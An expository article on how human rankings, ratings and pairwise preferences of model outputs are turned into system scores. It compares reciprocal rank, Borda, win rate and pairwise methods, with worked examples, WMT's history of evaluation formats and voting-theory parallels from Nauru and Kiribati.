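# Turning human rankings of model outputs into scores: rankings, ratings and pairwise preferences

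## What annotators are asked and what the scores are for

In human evaluation, people called annotators judge what a generative system produces, such as a translation, a summary, a chatbot's answer or an image. Researchers still rely on human evaluation because automatic measures often match people's judgements poorly. The most popular of these measures count the words a text shares with a reference text. A system is the model or configuration under evaluation, and an output is the one text or image it gave for one prompt. A system's score comes from the annotators' judgements of its outputs.

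An evaluator has to decide what to ask annotators for and how to turn their answers into a score for each system. These decisions are easy to confuse, but neither determines the other. Annotators might be asked to give each output a number, put several outputs in order, or choose between two. If they have ranked the outputs of several systems, the evaluator could average each system's ranks. The evaluator could also use the reciprocal-rank score, which gives a full point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, or Borda points, which give one point for every output ranked below. Another option is to break the rankings into pairs and fit a strength to each system with the Bradley-Terry model. These methods can produce different winners from the same rankings.

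Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had annotators rank five summaries of the same news article and reported each system's average rank. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank three English translations of the same Chinese sentence. They then converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates a skill level for each competitor. The human translation scored 1.94, one machine translation 1.20 and the other −3.14. The annotators gave only rankings, not these scores, and Läubli and colleagues concede that such scores may be difficult to interpret.

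### The formats of judgement

In a direct rating, the annotator scores each output on a fixed scale. The scale may have a few steps, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, which researchers often call a Likert scale, or it may be a slider from 0 to 100. The annotator can rate an output without seeing any others.

In a ranking, the annotator orders several outputs for the same prompt from best (rank 1) to worst. Only some studies allow ties. The outputs ranked together are called the comparison set. An output's rank depends on this set as well as on the output itself, so the same summary can come first among weak summaries and fourth among strong ones.

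In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two outputs and may or may not be allowed to declare a tie. Best-worst scaling is a shortened ranking in which the annotator sees a set of outputs and names only the best and the worst. It takes less effort than a full ranking and loses little information when sets are small. With four outputs, a full ranking settles six pairs, while naming the best and the worst settles five, leaving open only the order of the middle two. With five outputs, it settles seven of the ten pairs.

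An evaluator can always turn one annotator's ratings of several outputs into a ranking, with ties where two outputs received the same rating. The evaluator can't recover the ratings from a ranking without further assumptions, because an annotator who would have rated four outputs 90, 88, 85 and 20 gives the same ranking as one who would have rated them 90, 40, 35 and 30.

### Scores for outputs, scores for systems

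What an evaluator should ask annotators depends on what the score is for. A publisher deciding whether one translated passage can go out unedited needs a verdict on that passage, and the translation system's average score is of limited help. Researchers more often want to evaluate the system and use judgements of individual outputs as data. Steen and Markert say they care much more about whether independent runs of a study would give consistent system scores than about the score of any one document. Annotators may disagree a good deal about single outputs while their average scores still separate the systems.

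The distinction has practical consequences at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups submit translation systems for a yearly comparison. WMT also tests automatic measures of translation quality, and WMT (2026) compares their predictions with human scores for both segments of text and whole systems. A separate task that year is to predict, yes or no, whether a given segment is free of errors, which a system's average score could not show.

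System scores can be used to select the best model or to describe how good a model is. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) draw this distinction in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice for generated text, and think current practice concentrates on selection. Rankings and pairwise comparisons suit selection but are a poor basis for description, because one translation can rank first in a set of four even if all four are useless. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, wanted to know whether a translation system was good enough to put into use, so they needed ratings that meant the same thing across language pairs.

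Some pairwise tasks include a little direct rating. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons that visitors can vote with on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The last button separates a tie between two bad answers from other ties. However, a visitor who prefers one of two bad answers may well vote for it, and that vote doesn't record that both were bad.

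### Ordinal and interval scales

Values on an ordinal scale have only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. For example, a rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 25. An average temperature therefore makes sense, but an average finishing place is harder to interpret because it treats every gap between neighbouring places as the same size.

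Ranks are ordinal. Ratings may be ordinal too, even though they are numbers on a fixed scale, as temperatures are. On the five-point scale of Licht and colleagues, annotators judge how closely a translation matches its source in meaning. A 1 means that the sentences share very little detail, and a 2 means that they share some details but differ on something important. A 4 means that they are paraphrases, and a 5 means that they also match in style and emphasis. There is no obvious reason to think that the step from 1 to 2, which concerns basic content, equals the step from 4 to 5, which concerns tone. Licht and colleagues also tried a version that merged 4 and 5.

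Yet their correction for lenient annotators assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal. Every annotator rates a common set of sentence pairs, and if one of them averages 3.2 where the consensus is 3.0, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all of that annotator's scores. That 0.2 has to mean the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The assumption is very common and may well be harmless in practice. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count in which 68 of 85 recent papers treated ordinal ratings as interval data, and a study in which doing so made statistical tests less able to detect real differences. A slider with 100 positions gives finer numbers but does not by itself make the distance from 20 to 30 equal to the distance from 80 to 90.

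The problem is harder to overlook with rankings, because annotators who rank outputs give no distances between them. Whoever turns the ranks into points has to supply those distances.

### How the formats changed

Machine translation has the longest record of trying one format after another. Licht and colleagues trace it back to a 1990s evaluation by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which people scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, or how much of the content was preserved. The scores had vague labels, such as "much meaning" for a 3 in adequacy and "non-native English" for a 3 in fluency. WMT used the same scale in its first human evaluation, in 2006.

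A year later the organisers compared three formats, which Koehn (2007) lists in *Evaluating Evaluation*: scores for adequacy and fluency, rankings of whole translated sentences, and rankings of parts of sentences. The last format came from the suspicion that long sentences are hard to rank because systems make their mistakes in different places. The organisers measured how well annotators agreed with each other and with themselves, and how long a judgement took. According to Läubli and colleagues, relative ranking gave better results than Likert scales on both kinds of agreement. For many years afterwards, WMT annotators ranked up to five outputs at a time. Licht and colleagues find the move to ranking unsurprising, since the organisers mainly wanted to put the systems in order and did not need an absolute measure of quality.

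Ranking took more work as the number of systems grew, since ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Läubli and colleagues also object that a ranking doesn't show how much better one system is than another. Direct Assessment replaced ranking. The annotator sees one translation at a time and moves a slider to score it from 0 to 100. WMT (2017) announced it as the official human evaluation. The organisers also standardised each annotator's scores so that they could pool scores from harsh and generous annotators, but a standardised score is relative to the other translations the same annotator rated.

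Later methods asked annotators to mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme from the translation industry, annotators sort each mistake into a category such as omission or capitalisation, and a formula combines the counts into one score. Under Error Span Annotation, which WMT adopted in 2024, annotators highlight mistakes without categorising them, then give the translation an overall score. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used Error Span Annotation for all but two language pairs, where they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics.

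The organisers changed the format again for 2026, and WMT (2026) lists "contrastive human evaluation" among the year's largest changes. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the protocol. Annotators see several translations of the same document on one screen, mark minor and major errors in each, and give each a score from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. They see competing outputs side by side again, as in the ranking years, but now rate them instead of ranking them.

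Summarisation had no comparable central contest in recent years, and researchers mostly chose for themselves what to ask annotators. Steen and Markert found 105 papers presenting new summarisation systems at the main computational-linguistics venues from 2017 to 2019. Only 58 of these compared systems with human annotators, in a total of 95 studies. Likert-type ratings were the most common method, used in 43 studies. About a third of the studies used some kind of comparison, either pairwise comparison (14), ranking (9) or best-worst scaling (9). The remaining 20 used question answering (14), yes-or-no judgements (4) or something else (2). The number of systems compared also matters for ranking, and 66 of the 95 studies compared four or fewer.

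Counts for text generation more broadly look similar. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 papers with Likert scales, 10 with pairwise comparisons and 2 with best-worst scaling. The review appeared in August 2026, but this count stops at 2023, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

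Pairwise comparison is the usual format for general-purpose language models in 2026. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes it as a dominant way of evaluating them and gives Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, as a leading example. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models chosen by the platform side by side, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that image generators are compared through the same blind voting, and that the resulting rankings have become the de facto standard for comparing models overall.

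Even here, the score depends on the formula as well as the votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes the leaderboard as using an Elo-based rating, a method from chess, while *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes such votes as data for the Bradley-Terry model. *Who Defines "Best"?* also warns that preference votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and give only a weak incentive for factual correctness, honesty and safety. Changing the formula would not fix this, because the visitors were never asked about those qualities separately.

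Direct rating is still used alongside the arenas. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which concerns teams that build applications on language models, names two human methods, pairwise preference and scoring from 1 to 5 against written criteria. It adds that pairwise comparison often gives higher agreement because the task is simpler. Steen and Markert's results suggest some caution about comparative formats in general, since ranking did better than rating for one quality of a summary and worse for another.

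### Nine rankings of four systems

A small artificial data set is enough to show how much depends on the conversion. Nine annotators each rank four outputs, one from each of the systems A, B, C and D, without ties. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- A, B, C, D (four annotators)
- C, B, D, A (three annotators)
- D, B, C, A (two annotators)

Counting how often each system received each rank gives this table.

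| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Which system is best depends on what the scores are for. A has the most first places, but more than half of the annotators put it last. All nine annotators place B second. C has one first place fewer than A and never comes last. D is hard to defend, because it has fewer first places than C and four last places. A company that wants a product some customers will love might give the most weight to first places, while one that has to give everybody the same system might worry more about last places.

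## Turning ranks into points: reciprocal rank, mean rank and other rules

An evaluator with rankings like these nine can use a positional scoring rule, which sets in advance how many points each place earns. An output ranked first gets w(1) points, one ranked second gets w(2), and so on down to w(m) for the last of m outputs. A system's score is the average of the points its outputs earned over all the rankings. The weights can be any numbers, as long as a worse place never earns more than a better one and first place earns more than last.

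The evaluator needs only the table of rank counts to apply such a rule. System A came first four times and last five times, so its score is (4 × w(1) + 5 × w(4))/9 for any weights. The table doesn't record which system beat which.

### Reciprocal rank

The reciprocal-rank score gives an output at rank r a weight of w(r) = 1/r. With four outputs, first to fourth place earn 1, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25 points. A system that always comes first scores 1, and one that always comes last among m outputs scores 1/m, so the lowest possible score is 0.25 with four outputs and 0.1 with ten.

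If annotators ranked at random, each output's expected score would be the average of the weights. With four outputs that is (1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25)/4 = 0.521. It is 0.75 with two outputs, 0.457 with five and 0.293 with ten. A score of 0.5 is therefore slightly below chance with four outputs and slightly above it with five, so a reciprocal-rank score is very hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were compared.

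When every annotator ranks all four systems, the average of the systems' scores is also 0.521, because the points in each ranking add up to 2.083. One system's score can therefore rise only if another's falls. If all four systems got much better between two evaluations but kept their order, their scores would not change.

The gaps between reciprocal-rank weights shrink quickly, from 0.5 between first and second to 0.167 between second and third and 0.083 between third and fourth. Moving up from second to first adds six times as many points as moving up from fourth to third. These gaps explain most of the differences between reciprocal rank and the other rules.

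The average of the reciprocals is therefore at least as high as the reciprocal of the average rank, and the two are equal only if the system always gets the same rank. Suppose one annotator ranks a system first and another ranks it fourth. Its reciprocal-rank score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, while its average rank is 2.5, the reciprocal of which is 0.4. A system ranked second and third has the same average rank but a reciprocal-rank score of only 0.417. Among systems with the same average rank, the one whose ranks are more spread out tends to score higher.

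Systems with different average ranks can have the same mean reciprocal rank. A system that three annotators all ranked second scores 0.5, and its average rank is 2. A system with one first place and two last places among four outputs also scores (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, but its average rank is 3.

### Mean rank, Borda score and win rate

Mean rank is the average of a system's ranks, and lower is better. The Borda score is the average number of outputs ranked below the system's output, so with four outputs, first to fourth place earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The average win rate is the share of rival outputs that the system's output outranked.

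When every ranking is complete, these are three ways of writing the same number. An output at rank r has m − r outputs below it, out of m − 1 rivals. Averaging over the rankings gives

Borda score = m − mean rank

win rate = (m − mean rank)/(m − 1).

System A's ranks add up to 24 over nine rankings, so its mean rank is 2.67, its Borda score is 4 − 2.67 = 1.33, and its win rate is 1.33/3 = 0.444. The Borda score and win rate are both calculated from the mean rank, so agreement among the three doesn't confirm anything. The choice between them depends mostly on what readers will understand, and a win rate is probably the easiest to explain.

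Borda points can also run from m down to 1. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes this as the easiest way to carry out the method that the French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 1781. Adding one point to every place doesn't change the order, but starting from zero has the advantage that the points equal the number of pairwise wins.

Two cruder rules are also common. First-place share gives one point for first place and nothing for any other place. Best-minus-worst gives +1 for first, −1 for last and 0 for everything between, so the average score is the share of first places minus the share of last places. It suits best-worst scaling but also works with full rankings.

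The raw weights of these rules are hard to compare because they use different units. Shifting all the weights, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the order of the systems unchanged when the rankings are complete, so it is fair to rescale every rule until first place earns 1 and last place 0. With four outputs, the results are:

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-place share | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
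| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Best-minus-worst | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Borda score, mean rank, win rate | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Reciprocal rank lies halfway between first-place share and Borda for second place, and nearer to first-place share for third.

### The scores of the nine rankings

These are the scores of the four systems under each rule.

| System | Reciprocal rank | Mean rank | Borda score | Win rate | First-place share | Best-minus-worst |
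|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.583 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.444 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| B | 0.500 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.556 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| D | 0.444 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.222 | −0.222 |

A wins on reciprocal rank and first-place share, B wins on the Borda score, and C wins on best-minus-worst, although every column uses the same judgements.

Another approach is to compare the systems two at a time and count how many annotators preferred each. B beats A by five annotators to four, C by six to three and D by seven to two. B is therefore the head-to-head winner, a system that a majority prefers to each of the others. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who criticised Borda's proposal and wanted elections decided by such contests. A loses to each of the other systems by five to four, making it the head-to-head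 loser. Yet reciprocal rank puts A first and B third.

Rescaling the weights so that last place earns 0 points and first place earns 1 shows why. A's four first places give it a score of 4/9 = 0.444. B came second every time, so its score equals the value of second place, and it beats A if that value is more than 0.444. C has three first places and six third places, so it beats A if third place is worth more than 1/6 = 0.167. Under reciprocal rank, second place is worth 0.333 and third place 0.111, so A beats both B and C. Under Borda, second place is worth 0.667 and third place 0.333, so B and C both beat A.

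Reciprocal rank also hardly distinguishes last place from third. If the five annotators who ranked A last had ranked it third, its score would have risen by only 0.046. The four annotators who preferred A to B all ranked A first and B second, and each gave A half a point more than B.

### Borda and the head-to-head loser

The Borda score could not have put A first. Borda points count pairwise wins, so a system's Borda score is the sum of the shares of annotators who preferred it to each rival. Fewer than half of the annotators prefer a head-to-head loser in any contest, so its Borda score is below (m − 1)/2. That is the average score of all m systems, so a head-to-head loser can't be first. By the same argument, a head-to-head winner is above average and can't be last.

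Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that, with three or more candidates, Borda is the only positional scoring rule that never puts a head-to-head loser first. Rules count as the same here if their weights differ only by an added constant or a positive scale factor.

Reciprocal rank can give the highest score to a system that loses every pairwise comparison. Suppose 49 of 100 annotators rank a system first and 51 rank it last, while its three rivals share the remaining places about equally. The system loses to each rival by 49 to 51, but its reciprocal-rank score is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.618, while its rivals average 0.489. A first and a last place together are worth more than two average places, which helps a system that divides opinion sharply. With Borda points, first and last place average 1.5, the same as all four places, and the system scores 1.47, just below average.

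The general proof works the same way. If the weights are not equally spaced, some mixture of places has a middling average rank but earns more than the average number of points. If a system gets a very slightly worse mixture than that, and its rivals are shuffled evenly through the other places, it narrowly loses each contest but still has the highest score.

Borda can miss the head-to-head winner, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose three annotators rank three systems P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P. P beats both rivals by three to two, but Q wins under Borda, with 1.4 to P's 1.2. Reciprocal rank puts P first, with 0.733 to Q's 0.700. No positional rule finds the head-to-head winner in every case, though Borda may do so more often than the alternatives. Reilly cites a 1984 simulation by Samuel Merrill that compared seven voting systems in an electorate of 25, where Borda was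 the most likely to select the head-to-head winner. Sometimes no such winner exists, because one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X.

In the nine rankings, a majority prefers any of the other systems to A, so an evaluator choosing one system for everybody would have trouble defending the choice of A.

### Where the reciprocal weights come from

Mean reciprocal rank is best known as a measure of search and question-answering systems. For each query, the evaluator finds the first correct item in the system's ranked list and divides 1 by its rank, then averages the results over all queries. If the first correct item is third, the query scores 1/3, and later correct items add nothing. If no item is correct, the query usually scores 0. Researchers generally trace the measure to the 1999 question-answering track of TREC, a series of shared evaluations run by the US National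 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Overview* of that track describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of question-answering systems that were not limited to one domain.

Search evaluation and human rankings use the same reciprocal-rank arithmetic but score different things. In search, the system being evaluated produces the list, and its score depends on the rank of a single item. In human evaluation, annotators rank the competing systems, and every system earns points. The reason for the weights also applies only to search. A searcher reads from the top and stops at the first good answer, so a correct answer in third place means reading two bad ones first. An annotator who ranks four translations has already read all four, and no one will later read down the ranked list.

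A closer precedent is the voting system of Nauru, a Pacific island state. Voters rank all the candidates in their district, and since 1971 each first preference has counted as 1 vote, each second as 1/2, each third as 1/3 and so on. The candidates with the highest totals win the district's two or more seats. This is called the Dowdall rule, after Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice who persuaded the cabinet to adopt it. Apart from the number of winners, it is identical to the reciprocal-rank score, with voters as annotators and candidates as systems.

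Reilly points out that under Nauru's rule a candidate needs two second preferences, or three third preferences, to make up for one first preference, so a widely acceptable minor candidate has much less chance against a dominant one than under Borda. The weights fall less steeply than the exponential decline he describes. If they halved each time, a fourth preference would be worth 1/8, but in Nauru it is worth 1/4.

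Nauru's experience gives little support for these particular numbers, since nobody seems to have measured how much more Nauruans care about their first choice than their second. According to Reilly, official records indicate that the government wanted to simplify the system inherited from Australia, which required complicated vote transfers between candidates.

### The case for top-heavy weights

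There are still decent reasons to give the top places more weight than Borda does. The most practical is that people often use only the best output. Someone who asks four image generators for a logo keeps one picture and doesn't care which of the others came third or fourth. An evaluator who wants to predict which system such people would pick should care mostly about first places. Taken strictly, this argument supports first-place share. Reciprocal rank is a compromise for cases where the second-best output also has some value.

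Low ranks may also contain less information, but this is an empirical claim about annotators and could easily be wrong. Reilly reports a common criticism of preferential voting, that lower preferences can decide the result even though they may not reflect anything voters really want. Annotators might similarly compare the two best summaries carefully and then put three poor ones in any order. Borda would then give the careless part of the ranking as much weight as the careful part. But an output with an obvious blunder may be the easiest to place, in which case last places would be more reliable than the choice between first and second.

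Voters may also misreport their lower preferences to hurt a strong rival of their favourite. In Kiribati, another Pacific state, members of parliament nominated presidential candidates by giving 4, 3, 2 and 1 Borda points to their top four choices. In 1991, two groups agreed to swap preferences and kept the popular opposition leader off the ballot. Annotators who don't know or care which system wrote which output have no such motive.

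Borda defended equal gaps by arguing that a voter who ranks three candidates gives no reason to think the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom. Reilly finds this unconvincing, and he also calls Nauru's assumption in some ways just as arbitrary. I think he is about right on the shape of the weights, but Borda points also have the advantage of counting pairwise wins, which annotators actually judge. Averaging reciprocal ranks treats first place as worth twice as much as second, although nothing an annotator does corresponds to that ratio.

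Where a bad output does real harm, as it might in a translated medical leaflet, the largest gap in points should instead be between the lowest ranks. A rule that gives one point for every place except last would score B and C at 1, D at 0.556 and A at 0.444.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion merges several ranked lists by giving each item 1/(k + r) points for rank r in each list and ordering items by their total points. Increasing the constant k makes the reciprocal weights as flat as one likes. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, used it to combine document rankings from several search systems. They report that the merged list was consistently better than any single system's list, and better than the list from a standard method based on Condorcet's pairwise contests.

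A typical value of k is 60. Ayela and Sahni (2026), in *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA*, use it to find solved exam questions to show to a language model. Their system can search one collection in the question's language and another covering all languages. When the first collection has fewer than 20 examples, they merge the two sets of results and give ranks from the first twice the weight.

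Reciprocal rank fusion usually sets k = 60, which gives the first four places 1/61, 1/62, 1/63 and 1/64. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, these weights are 1, 0.656, 0.323 and 0, which are nearly Borda's. With only a handful of outputs, the method therefore behaves much more like Borda than like reciprocal rank. In a list of a thousand documents, the weights are still strongly top-heavy, because 60 is small compared with the length of the list.

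For the nine rankings, the final order depends on k. With k = 0 it is A, C, B, D. With k = 1 the places earn 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and A, B and C tie at 0.333. For any larger k the order is B, C, A, D, the same as Borda's. An evaluator who reports using reciprocal rank fusion therefore needs to give k, because it can change the winner.

### Uses on model outputs

Evaluators have often averaged the ranks that people gave to model outputs, as Steen and Markert did with summaries. In the examples of reciprocal weights described below, language models did the ranking. These examples show how the rules behave, but they can't show that reciprocal rank suits human judgements.

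Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had models answer each question eight times, and each time list several possible answers from most to least likely. They then combined the eight lists by reciprocal rank, by Borda points or by instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places. Because the questions had correct answers, it was possible to check which rule chose best. Averaged over six sets of questions, these are the percentages of correct answers for three small models:

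| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.47 | 65.23 | 64.67 | 65.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | 64.76 | 64.72 | 65.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66 | 54.56 | 53.94 | 54.26 |

Reciprocal rank beat Borda for all three models, but by at most 1.12 percentage points, and on one set of general-knowledge questions Borda did better with all three. The larger gain over majority voting is harder to interpret, because under majority voting the models gave a single answer each time, so the question put to them changed along with the rule. It seems natural that top-heavy weights would do well here, since a broadly acceptable second choice doesn't help when only one answer is correct, as it might in translation, where several outputs can be good.

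Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, use reciprocal ranks to select exam-style questions for testing search systems. A language model writes several candidate questions, and a language model ranks them separately on four criteria (connectivity, fluency, essentiality and validity). Each candidate's score is the sum of its four reciprocal ranks. Cho and Lee call this a form of reciprocal rank fusion, but their formula has no constant k, so first place earns twice as many points as second. They prefer ranks to the model's confidence scores because those scores are poorly calibrated across criteria.

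Their claim that a higher total indicates broader consensus among the criteria is more doubtful. A candidate ranked first on two criteria and last of four on the other two gets 2.5 points, while one ranked second on all four gets 2. Borda points would be safer if the aim is a question with no serious weakness, because they give the first candidate 6 and the second 8.

*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) uses Borda points to compare language models that give financial advice. Two other language models were the judges. For each of 504 questions, one judge ranked all the anonymous answers three times and the other five times, with the answers shuffled each time, and Theerthala averaged the points. The judges' rankings were fairly close, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79, and Theerthala thinks most of their disagreements were swaps between neighbouring answers.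 Such a swap changes each answer's Borda total by one point, wherever in the ranking it happens. With reciprocal weights and a list of eight, it would change each total by 0.5 at the top and 0.018 at the bottom, so reciprocal rank would be the steadier rule only if the judges agreed about the best answers.

One part of *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models used as judges agree with people. Six crowd workers provided 300 annotations in all, ranking texts from a pool of 16 language models. Koo and colleagues compared each worker's ranking with each model's using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. The average was 0.44. Rank-biased overlap measures how similar two rankings are, but it doesn't give the ranked systems scores.

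### Ties, partial rankings and rankings of different lengths

The formulas so far assume that every annotator ranks all the outputs in strict order. Real rankings have ties and gaps, so the evaluator needs a convention for handling them. The choice often matters little with Borda points, but with reciprocal rank it can change scores by more than the difference between two systems.

An annotator may tie two of four outputs for first, or tie all four. The evaluator could give every tied output the best, worst or average rank in the group, or average the points for the places that the tied outputs occupy.

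| Convention | Points for each of two outputs tied for first | Points for each of four tied outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best rank | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of the points | 0.750 | 0.521 |
| Reciprocal of the average rank | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Worst rank | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Under the best-rank convention, an annotator who can't tell any of the outputs apart gives all of them a perfect score, so systems whose outputs often tie at the top will look better than they should. The worst-rank convention has the opposite effect. Averaging the points has the strongest case, because the points in each ranking still total 2.083 and a tied output gets the score it would get on average if ties were broken at random. Averaging the ranks gives the same result as averaging the points for Borda points, but not for reciprocal rank, where the ranks 1 and 4 average 0.625 points but their mean rank of 2.5 gives 0.4.

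Evaluators also need a rule for ranking the output that follows a tie. After a two-way tie for first, some rank the next output third and others rank it second. Under reciprocal rank, it gets 0.333 points if ranked third and 0.5 if ranked second, although the annotator placed two outputs above it in both cases.

Final scores can also tie. Nauru's Electoral Act of 2016, quoted on International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* page, breaks a tie for the last seat by deducting the points each candidate earned from last places. The candidate with the most points remaining stays in. If they are still tied, the commissioner does the same with second-last places and so on, and finally uses a coin toss or a draw. Applied to the two systems that both scored 0.5 earlier, this would favour the one that was always second over the one with a first place and two last places. The tie-break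 slightly offsets how little credit the scoring rule otherwise gives for consistency.

In a partial ranking, the annotator orders only some of the outputs, so the evaluator has to decide how many points the rest earn. Nauru's elections avoid this problem by requiring voters to number every candidate. Suppose ten annotators each see four outputs and name only the best one, and two name a certain system's output. Under reciprocal rank, the system scores 0.2 if unranked outputs earn nothing, and 0.489 if they share the points for second, third and fourth place equally. If the evaluator averages only the rankings that include the system, it scores a perfect 1, although eight of the ten annotators preferred another output.

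That last convention is wrong here, though it suits a system whose output the annotator never saw. A data file may record both cases as a blank, so the evaluator has to keep a list of the outputs each annotator was shown, as well as the ranking.

Differences in ranking length distort scores even when every ranking is complete. Second place scores 0.5 under reciprocal rank whether the system lost to its only rival or beat three out of four. Suppose one system always appears in pairs and always loses, while another always appears in sets of five and always comes third. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.333, even though the first never beat a rival and the second beat half of its rivals. Mean rank, where lower is better, also puts the first system ahead, at 2 against 3. Raw Borda points put the second system ahead, at 2 against 0, but they favour systems that appear in long rankings, because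 there are more rivals to beat.

Subtracting the score expected by chance helps somewhat. The losing system is then 0.25 below chance and the other 0.123 below, which is the right order. But the second system still looks worse than average even though it beat half of its rivals, because third place of five earns less than the average of the five places. Dividing each ranking's Borda points by the number of rivals gives 0 and 0.5, the scores one would want. This is the win rate again, calculated separately for each ranking. It no longer depends on the ranking's length, but it still depends on who the rivals were.

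## Turning rankings into pairwise wins and fitted strengths

An evaluator can also treat a ranking as a set of pairwise results. A ranking of m outputs contains m(m − 1)/2 results, so a ranking of four contains six. Adding up the results over all annotators shows how often each system beat each of the others. The nine rankings contain 54 results, of which B wins 18, C 15, A 12 and D 9.

These 54 results are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Six independent choices between pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are possible rankings of four outputs. The results also share outputs, so if a system gives nonsense for one prompt, it loses to every rival in that ranking, and one bad output counts as several losses.

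If five systems are equally good and the rankings are random, the number of rivals that a system beats in one ranking is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which has a variance of 2. The variance would be 1 if the system's four results were independent. A formula that assumes independence would therefore make the standard error of the system's win rate about 30% too small.

The usual remedy is to resample related comparisons as a group. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), which tests how well language models build interactive data dashboards, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling whole tasks, so all the comparisons on one task enter or leave the sample together. *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) instead sampled single pairs from simulated five-way rankings. Its ranges for each system's rank missed the true rank in at most 3.4% of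 cases, when 5% would have been acceptable, so sampling pairs individually may do little harm in that setting.

### Circular preferences

An annotator might prefer X's translation to Y's because it is more accurate, Y's to Z's because it is more fluent, and Z's to X's because it keeps the tone. Three separate comparisons would record this cycle, but an annotator who ranks all three translations has to break it somewhere, and the evaluator can't tell afterwards that it existed.

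Many circles are only noise. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a circle a quarter of the time. Circles are therefore a useful check on annotators, but the evaluator loses that check by asking for rankings, because a single ranking always looks consistent even when the annotator is not. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reports a case where two systems had produced the same Czech sentence. One annotator ranked it second for one system and fifth for the other, and in another ranking placed it fifth and fourth.

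Circles can still appear when the evaluator combines many rankings, because each majority can consist of different annotators. The English-to-Czech results that Bojar and colleagues analysed contain one. The University of Edinburgh's system beat an anonymous online service in 39% of comparisons, lost in 32% and tied in the rest. The online service beat CU-Tecto, a system from Charles University in Prague, by 56% to 29%. CU-Tecto then beat Edinburgh's system by 44% to 36%. These percentages are probably based on fewer than a hundred rankings per pair, so chance could explain the circle.

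### One ranking of five or ten comparisons

To rank five translations, an annotator reads the source sentence and five outputs, whereas comparing the same outputs in ten separate pairs means reading twenty outputs. Koehn gives this as the reason WMT used five-way rankings, which produced ten pairwise results faster than ten separate comparisons would have. He leaves open whether the procedure distorts the results.

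However, ten separate comparisons can cover ten prompts, while one ranking covers only one. In the example of five equal systems, the four results that each system gets from one ranking give about as much information as two independent results, so the whole ranking is equivalent to about five comparisons on different prompts. Those five comparisons would require reading ten outputs and five sources. The ranking still takes less reading, but the difference is much smaller than the count of ten results suggests.

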